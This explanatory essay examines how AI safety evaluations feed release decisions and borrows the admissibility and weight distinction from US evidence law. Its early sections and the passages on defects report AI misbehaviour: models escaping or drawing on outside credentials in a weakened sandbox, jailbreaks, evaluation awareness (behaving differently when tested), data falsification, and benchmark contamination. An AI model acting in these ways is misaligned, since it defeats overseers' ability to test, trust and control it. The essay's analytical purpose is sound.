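# Should one body decide which AI safety evaluations count and another weigh them?

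## How safety evaluations reach a release decision

A safety evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run these tests before a release decision, in which they decide whether to deploy a model, publicly or inside the company, and whether to attach conditions. Outside organisations and government institutes test many of the same models. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

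### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

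A behaviour test checks whether a model does something it should not when it has the chance. Anthropic placed its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

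A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold when somebody tries to get past them. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model carry out requests it should refuse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse. The blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

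### From the test run to the executive

Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking test on an unreleased model, and the model breaks into the practice network in 4 of 10 attempts. This is a warning result, meaning it counts against release. Several people handle it before an executive does.

The team running the test has to decide what counts as an attempt, because tools can crash and time can run out. In its account of Zero Energy, Engadget reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved "every run it finished", which excludes unfinished runs. In the invented case, an evaluator who drops two failed runs as technical faults changes the result from 4 of 10 to 4 of 8.

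The team can also redo the test with better prompts, extra software tools or additional training for the task, which can each bring out abilities that a plain test misses. The AI Security Institute described these methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* and conceded that it was far from claiming to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model. A low score may therefore reflect weak testing.

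The next step is scoring, which is easy for a break-in because the model either finds the "flag" hidden in the target computer or does not. Open-ended answers, such as advice on a laboratory procedure, need a grader, either a human expert or another AI model following experts' marking instructions. AISI calibrates its automatic graders against human scores, but it advised against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, partly because graders make mistakes. A reviewer who distrusts the grading can order a regrade or give the score less weight.

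After that somebody decides whether the result calls for more testing. AISI described three tiers:

- light automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting
- standard tests with some manual work, which take one to two weeks
- elevated tests, including full red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw harmful behaviour or abilities out of the model), which can take several weeks.

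A worrying finding in one tier triggers the next, while testing usually stops after a reassuring result, which counts in favour of release. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means worrying results are checked again more often than reassuring ones. AISI listed missed dangers in the lighter tiers as an open problem.

Inside a company, the second look often follows a fix. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers go through a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before deciding on release. If the 4 of 10 came from an early version, the developer can add safeguards, repeat the test and rely on the new score. That may well be the right score for the product customers will use, but the old one is still some evidence of what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

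Developers usually publish a report called a "system card" with a new model, and it often mentions evaluation results. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what such reports include, and that the cards can give little detail about how the testers reached their results. A developer might report the 4 of 10 result with its full method, mention it in a sentence, or omit it. Some outside evaluators publish their complete reports on their own websites, which makes it harder for a developer to leave a result out unnoticed.

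The developer's leadership makes the final decision and can release a model despite a bad result. For example, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Leaders can also discount a result if they doubt that it predicts behaviour outside the test. One reason for doubt is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic recorded more signs of this awareness in Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, than in any other recent Claude model. It acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and it also drew on other evidence, including monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. The 3.1% result from the sandbox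 is less reassuring if the model could tell that it was being tested.

Developers can also gather results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. Sometimes the same body, such as a regulator, both reviews the case and makes the decision.

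### Who tests and who decides

Developers test their own models and invite outsiders to test them too. AISI, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The developer controls how much time the outsiders get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. When there is no time to run a test, its results can't inform the release decision, so the developer's schedule affects what evidence is available.

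In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has other business, would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then five developers had agreed to give it access to models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers were supplying it with versions with reduced guardrails to test, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

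CAISI has skill but little authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to it. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It has no direct regulatory powers either, though it appears to have more influence within its own government.

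None of these testers approves a release. The developer does that, unless a government steps in.

### The United States in December 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", who are selected users given access before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing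 or preclearance.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 1 July Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had given permission for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to return. A week later Axios reported that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch.

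Two think tanks concluded that the voluntary scheme amounted to a requirement for approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto preapproval regime. Both publications argue a case, but the main facts do not depend on them. OpenAI itself attributed its limited launch to a government request and said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to Stratfor.

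So the description is fair for June and July 2026, except that the legal instrument was export controls, not the executive order. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI, having seen this, complied with a request.

Whether releases since then have needed the same permission is much less clear. The administration finalised its testing framework in August and had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who may see it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

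Test results seem to have played a small part in the June decisions. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders close to the president. The government had taken over part of the release decision without any public rule on what evidence it would consider.

In September the White House turned to self-policing by the companies. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed a one-page accord on 29 September. They committed each company to four layers of control, which the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out:

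- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test. Companies pick their own auditors, who need no government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports that flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might provide enforcement by acting against a company that breaks a public promise.

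The six companies set deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

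These auditors will examine a company's controls, but none of the four layers gives them the power to decide whether a particular test result counts or to delay a release. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, contrasts this arrangement with the rules for drug companies, which may not approve their own drugs, and for Boeing, which may not certify its own aircraft.

### A result the company would like to set aside

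The OpenAI models that AISI tested on Zero Energy lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have. Another company might learn, a week before launch, that its new model also breaks in 12 times out of 12 when tested without guardrails. Its executives might want to leave the result out of the release file, arguing that no customer will ever use the version the institute tested, so the score is not evidence about the product.

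The institute's staff would answer that they tested without guardrails to learn what the guardrails block. A customer who finds a working jailbreak has something close to the model the staff tested, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 shows that resistance to jailbreaks can fall from one model to the next.

A company's executives could exclude a safety evaluation's result from a release decision, which is a question of admissibility, or admit it and give it little weight. At present the same company can decide both whether to admit a result and how much weight to give it, and it can make the first decision already knowing whether the result favors release. A separate body could rule on admissibility before the executives weigh the result. But that body could wrongly exclude a true warning because of a flaw in the test's method, and the executives might then never see it.

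## Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

American courts already divide these decisions. In a jury trial the judge rules on which evidence the jury may consider, and the jury decides what that evidence proves. (A judge who sits without a jury does both.) Lawyers have fought over the division for long enough that US evidence law has the most developed definitions of the three ideas involved:

- Admissibility is whether the decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all.
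- Weight is how much an admitted piece of evidence should move the decision.
- Sufficiency is whether all the admitted evidence together meets the standard for the decision.

In a jury trial, the judge is the gatekeeper, who can exclude evidence, and the jury is the weigher, which draws the final conclusion from the evidence the judge admits.

Suppose a neighbour saw a tall man leave a burgled house at dusk. A court would admit her testimony, because she saw the man herself and her account makes a tall suspect's guilt slightly more likely. A jury would probably give it little weight, since the light was poor and many men are tall. If the prosecutors had nothing else, their evidence would be insufficient, and the judge would have to acquit without sending the case to the jury.

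Sufficiency also depends on the standard of proof, so the same testimony can be enough to win a lawsuit but not to convict someone of a crime. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the plaintiff in most civil cases only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence").

### How sure the judge has to be

In US federal trials, the judge decides whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege applies and whether the jury may hear the evidence, under Rule 104(a) as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. In making these decisions, the judge need not follow the evidence rules, except those on privilege, and so can consider material the jury will never see. The rule does not state how sure the judge must be, but the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the judge must find the necessary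 facts more likely true than not.

Rule 104(b) sets a lower threshold for evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a statement that is offered to prove someone's state of mind and is relevant only if that person heard it. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the person heard it.

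The two thresholds can produce opposite rulings. A judge might think there is a 40% chance that the person heard the statement. The judge would then exclude the statement under Rule 104(a), but would admit it under Rule 104(b) if a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%. The jury would disregard the statement if it concluded that the person never heard it.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers chaired by Furman, explains the lower threshold in U.S. Courts' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). The jury is usually in as good a position as the judge to answer such questions, and there is little risk of misleading it. But judges must apply the stricter standard when deciding whether a laboratory method works.

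The committee now wants to write the *Bourjaily* standard into Rule 104(a). It also wants to drop "conditional relevance" as a separate category, arguing that the relevance of nearly all evidence depends on another fact. The public can comment until 15 February 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

### The rule for experts

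Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, whose work most resembles a safety evaluation. The current text appears in U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The expert must have suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the "proponent", meaning the side that offers the testimony, must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
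- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

"Sufficient" in the second condition means enough to support the expert's opinion. It does not mean enough to win the case, and an expert with ample data may still testify for a side that loses.

These conditions grew out of three Supreme Court decisions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed their sons' birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer pointed to more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal tests, comparisons of chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. Since 1923, courts had usually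 required that other scientists generally accept an expert's methods, and the lower courts excluded the families' experts because their methods did not meet that test.

The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules had replaced that test. Trial judges now had to check for themselves that expert testimony was relevant and reliable. The justices suggested five things to consider: whether the theory can be tested or has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. They did not make any of the five a requirement. They also told judges to look "solely" at methods, not conclusions, and to leave "shaky but admissible evidence" to cross-examination and opposing witnesses. In 1995 the appeals court applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

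*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to every kind of expert. A tyre had blown out on the Carmichael family's minivan, killing a passenger. The tyre was old, with tread worn away in places and badly repaired punctures. The family's expert examined it by sight and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect, partly because he did not find enough of the signs he associated with misuse. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It accepted that an expert might learn a good deal by looking at and feeling a tyre, but the judge had to ask whether this expert's method could reliably show why this tyre had failed.

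### When a gatekeeper starts weighing

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), which came between them, made the judge's job harder to separate from the jury's. Robert Joiner, an electrician, had worked around PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, and developed lung cancer at 37. He had also smoked. His experts said PCBs had contributed to the cancer, citing experiments on infant mice and four studies of people.

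The trial judge excluded the experts. The mice had received massive doses by injection and had developed a different kind of cancer. Two of the human studies did not conclude that PCBs were linked to lung cancer. The third concerned exposure to a mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to other possible carcinogens as well as PCBs.

In *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, the Supreme Court held that a higher court should overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. This forgiving standard applies equally whether the judge admitted or excluded the expert. According to ELR's digest of the case, the Court also held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so. The judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

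In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges not to evaluate experts' conclusions. Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) observes that the Court softened this instruction in a single paragraph of *Joiner*. A judge can't assess the gap between data and a conclusion without forming some view of what the data show, which is most of what weighing evidence involves.

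Justice John Paul Stevens objected at the time. He argued in a partial dissent that *Daubert* left the strength of an expert's conclusions to the jury, and that a scientist could properly draw a conclusion from many studies together even if no single study established it. The trial judge had gone through Joiner's studies one at a time and found each wanting. A weigher would normally ask what they add up to. (Five weak studies that share the same flaw may add up to very little, so the trial judge could still have been right.)

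The committee tried to keep the two jobs apart in the notes to its 2000 amendment of Rule 702. It quoted an appeals court's statement that the proponent has to show only that an expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. It also allowed for two experts who use competing methods and disagree. But it accepted that when an expert reaches a conclusion no other expert would reach, the judge "may fairly suspect" that the expert had misapplied the method.

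That suggests a workable test. A gatekeeper may ask whether a careful expert could reach this conclusion from these data. A gatekeeper who asks whether the conclusion is true, or which of two careful experts is more persuasive, is doing the weigher's job. The test is harder to follow than to state, and because appeals courts review these rulings leniently, two judges could rule in opposite ways on the same studies and both rulings could stand.

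### When an exclusion ends the case

Excluding essential evidence can decide a case. Bonnie Weisgram died in a fire at her home, and her son sued Marley, the maker of an electric heater there. Three witnesses testified as experts that the heater was defective, and the jury found for the family. The appeals court then ruled that the testimony was speculative and that the trial judge should have excluded it. Because no reasonable jury could have found a defect without that testimony, the appeals court ordered judgment for Marley rather than a new trial.

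In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that appeals courts have this power. The family argued that they should have had a chance to find better evidence after learning that their experts' testimony was inadmissible. The Court answered that litigants had known since *Daubert* how demanding the standard was, and thought it implausible that they would hold back their best experts in the hope of a second try.

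The family lost because they had the burden of proof and, once their three witnesses were excluded, no evidence left that could meet it. The appeals court did not have to find that the heater was safe. If the law had required Marley to prove its heater safe, excluding the same witnesses would not have defeated the family's claim, because Marley would still have had to prove its own case.

### Does a weak basis affect weight or admissibility?

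Judges have disagreed for decades about experts who apply a respectable method to thin or doubtful facts. Some treat the weakness as a reason to exclude the expert. Others let the expert testify and leave the other side to expose the weakness in front of the jury.

*Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) is the best-known ruling for letting the jury judge the strength of expert evidence. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked with products containing benzene and developed a rare leukaemia. A toxicologist combined several kinds of evidence to argue that benzene can cause that disease. The trial judge excluded his testimony, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed. It held that weak factual support for an expert's opinion affects the opinion's weight, which is for the jury to decide.

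A brief on the website of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, called the ruling "a major retreat" from the safeguards of *Daubert* and *Joiner*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Milward eventually lost. The trial judge later excluded a different expert, who had linked benzene to Milward's own illness, and the First Circuit upheld that decision in 2016.

The argument for Milward's side starts from the adversary system, where cross-examination is good at exposing thin evidence. A lawyer can ask an expert in front of the jury how many studies they read and why they ignored the rest. Jurors are also supposed to settle disputed facts, and a judge who excludes an expert for relying on the wrong version of events has settled those facts before the jury can. Exclusion can end the case, as it did for the Weisgrams, so judges who exclude experts freely can deprive plaintiffs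 of a jury trial.

The opposing argument starts from the text of Rule 702, which makes "sufficient facts or data" a condition for testifying. A judge who leaves every complaint about the facts to the jury in effect removes that condition. The law firm RumbergerKirk makes this complaint in *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, where it accuses many federal courts of having "effectively abdicated" their role. One of its examples is *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, in which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, refused to exclude an expert over objections to his analysis. There is also a practical argument that jurors who lack the training to judge a method may also be unable to see that a conclusion goes further than the method allows.

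Both camps have an interest in how strictly courts admit expert testimony. Plaintiffs usually carry the burden of proof and need experts to meet it, so stricter admission helps the companies they sue.

The Advisory Committee took up the complaint in the late 2010s. In *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019), Judge Schroeder described a perception that many courts were leaving their gatekeeping to the jury. Concern about forensic evidence was a second motive. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that a report by presidential science advisers convinced him that something had to be done about the "sad state" of forensic testimony.

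The amendment took effect on 1 December 2023 and made two changes. First, it requires the proponent to show that the conditions are more likely than not met, whereas the old text did not state who had to prove them or to what standard. Second, the fourth condition used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods, and now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application, which directs the judge's attention to overstated conclusions.

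*Bourjaily* had already set this burden in 1987, and the committee had repeated it in its 2000 notes, but it was now harder for judges to overlook. In the notes printed in the U.S. Code, the committee wrote that rulings that treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis as a question of weight were "an incorrect application" of the rules. If an expert has a sufficient basis but has not read every study, the jury can still consider that gap when weighing the testimony. Judges also don't have to make a finding if nobody objects.

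So a federal judge can no longer properly treat a weak basis as always a question of weight. The judge must first find the basis good enough, and only then does the jury weigh any remaining weakness. But the amendment doesn't define "good enough", and the old dispute is now about what that means. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit threw out a damages award because the licence agreements an expert relied on did not support his claim about the royalty rate the parties had agreed. Two judges dissented in part, arguing that the majority had decided a factual dispute that belonged to the jury.

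### The proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't cover a machine's output that a party offers without an expert. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to fill the gap. Machine-generated evidence would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if the same evidence would be expert testimony coming from a person. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed, and comments closed in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics said that "machine-generated" could cover geolocation data and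 surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and held it back. Furman reports that the new version covers only AI and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges are to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system.

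The rule remains a draft. When the committee heard from experts on 15 October, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule, even if officials revived it, was more than three years from taking effect.

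Rule 707 would cover AI output offered as evidence in lawsuits. It would not cover tests of AI systems before release, and Rule 702 does not cover them either. A gatekeeper for safety evaluations could still use the criteria in both rules.

### One biology test, three questions

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and puts the results of a biology test in the file. The model correctly answered 44 of 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, or 22%, where specialists average 40%. The developer cites this as evidence that the model could not give a novice dangerous help. However, the testers used a version from two months earlier. They asked each question once, in plain words, with no software tools, improved prompts or extra training to bring out what the model could do.

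The gatekeeper first compares the result with the claim. The 22% may be a sound measurement of the old version under light testing, but the developer's claim differs in both respects, since it is about the new version in the hands of people who will try much harder.

The first question is whether a score from one version of a model is evidence about a later version. If the developer has changed only the tone of the model's answers since the test, a careful expert could reasonably apply the score to the new version. If the developer has trained the model on thousands of biology papers and repeated none of the questions, the gap between the versions is too great, and the gatekeeper should exclude the score as evidence about the new model. The developer could address this with fairly little work by asking both versions a sample of the questions. If the logs don't show which version the testers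 used, the developer can't make that comparison, and the gatekeeper should exclude the score.

These questions call for different thresholds. Whether the testers really used the version named in the file is a question of fact, and the gatekeeper could follow Rule 104(b) and leave it to the executives if the logs reasonably supported a finding that they did. Judging whether a score still applies after further training takes technical knowledge that executives may lack, which is a reason to use the stricter standard of Rule 104(a), with the burden on the developer.

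Asking each question once in plain words cannot show that a model is unable to help, so that claim is inadmissible. The gatekeeper could still admit the narrower statement that the earlier version scored 22% when tested this way. This follows the 2023 amendment, which requires an opinion to stay within what the method can support.

Other defects only reduce an evaluation's weight. For example, the testers might have tried several prompts but no extra training, or the new version might differ slightly from the old one. The number of questions hardly matters here, because chance alone would put the score between about 16% and 28%, well below the specialists' average.

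Some invented probabilities show how much the light testing weakens the evidence. Suppose a harmless model would score this low 95% of the time, and a dangerous one 80% of the time because nobody tried hard to bring out its ability. The low score is then only about 1.2 times (0.95 ÷ 0.80) as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Executives who began 50% confident that the model is harmless should move to 54%. If only 10% of dangerous models would score this low under thorough testing of the release version, the ratio would be 9.5 and the same score would take the executives to 90%.

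If the executives require 95% confidence before release, the thorough test is admissible and carries a lot of weight, but it is insufficient by itself. They would also need something more, such as strong results from tests of the model's safeguards. With only the light test, the file is insufficient mainly because nobody has seriously tested the model that customers will use, and arguing over the old score can't fix that.

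If the gatekeeper excludes the score and the file contains no other biology test, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof, as it did for the Weisgrams. A developer that must show its model is safe has to wait and test again. If the model's critics must show it is dangerous, the developer can release it with no biology evidence in the file.

Whether the score is high or low also matters. Had the old version scored 60% in the same light testing, the developer could not so easily have used either defect to dismiss the warning. More effort would probably have raised the score, and two more months of training would probably not have made the model worse at biology. A gatekeeper could therefore reasonably exclude the 22% and admit the 60%, even though the testers did the same things in both cases.

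## What can disqualify an AI evaluation result

The biology test was defective because the testers used an old version of the model and made little effort to bring out what it could do. Evaluators have documented several other defects since 2025. A defect justifies excluding a result when it means the result can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one on the claim it is being used to support. If the result still distinguishes them, but less clearly, the executives should see it and give it less weight.

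A result that is useless for one claim can be good evidence for another, so the body deciding which results count has to know what the testers meant to measure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* encourages evaluators to state what a test is for and whether the test represents typical users, experts or people with malicious aims.

### A different model from the one released

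A mismatch arises when the testers' version of a model differs from the one users will get. The versions may differ in their training or in the instructions, tools or safeguards around the model.

Leaving out a model's default instructions can greatly change an evaluation result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models caused harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in simulated offices. By default, users get a model with a "confirmation policy", which tells it when to stop and ask for approval. The rate of harm for GPT-5.6 Sol was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. A tester who left out the policy would have badly misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly misjudged GPT-6 Astra, and could not have known this without testing each model with and without it.

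Outside testers don't always get the final model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received what OpenAI called a near-final, representative version of Astra. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. Testers need the final version to see how the product behaves. They also need one without guardrails, because guardrails can hide the upper limit of a model's ability, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

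As with the biology test, a mismatch between the tested version and the release version should usually lower a result's weight rather than disqualify it, unless the developer can't show that the score still applies.

### Leaked questions and faulty scoring

Contamination means that a model was trained on the questions or answers, or looked them up during the test. Faulty scoring means that the test marks good answers wrong or bad answers right. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of coding ability, had both problems.

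The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of a bug and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI, which had curated the set in 2024, audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned.

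About 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, so an excellent programmer with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, but some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its solution from the task's ID alone. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

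Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it. Nobody knows how large either error is for a given model, so a gatekeeper can't assume they cancel out and should exclude such a score as evidence of coding ability.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace the earlier test, then audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. Only about 70% were sound by OpenAI's estimate, so some of those passes must have come from broken tasks. A gatekeeper who kept a list of approved tests would have to revise it often.

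AI graders add another source of error. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models could spot answers that the source documents did not support. The cheaper model returned its scores in the correct format every time. But given one supported and one unsupported answer, it would have ranked the pair correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 78% for the stronger model. A gatekeeper should therefore check how often a grader agrees with human experts on the same kind of question, not just whether its output is well formatted.

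If evaluators can identify the bad questions, they can drop them and rescore the test. Any remaining doubt affects how much weight the result should get, not whether it counts. Leaks are harder to trace. According to its statement of principles, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it has shared. Similar scores on both sets suggest that leaks made little difference.

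Some errors are discovered too late for any gatekeeper to exclude the result. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the system card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had configured the test wrongly.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's ability. It is weak when a capable user could plausibly draw out much more than the testers did.

METR (2024) advised testers to train a model to at least follow instructions and use tools, and to give it a command line and room to reason step by step. METR described this advice as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way.

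When the AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this result and calls avoidable weak elicitation (failing to draw out what a model can do) a "measurement failure". The software around the model also affects results. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's long hacking exercises when that software condensed the earlier work so that the model could keep track of it.

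Testers can check whether a score reflects the model's limit by running the same task at several budgets. If the score levels off, that is some evidence of a limit, although different tools might still raise the score. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, the gatekeeper should exclude it as evidence that the model lacks the ability and admit it only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

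Such checks take time, which outside testers often lack. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that short access causes false alarms as well as missed dangers because testers can't repeat surprising runs.

OpenAI also warns that testers with too large a budget can overstate a danger. The point is fair, though a developer has an obvious interest in making it. An attack that costs $10 million per attempt is less worrying than one that costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on Zero Energy. High expense is a reason to give a warning less weight but not to exclude it, since some attackers are rich and the price of running models may fall.

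### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Apollo's simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference may overstate the improvement, because in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

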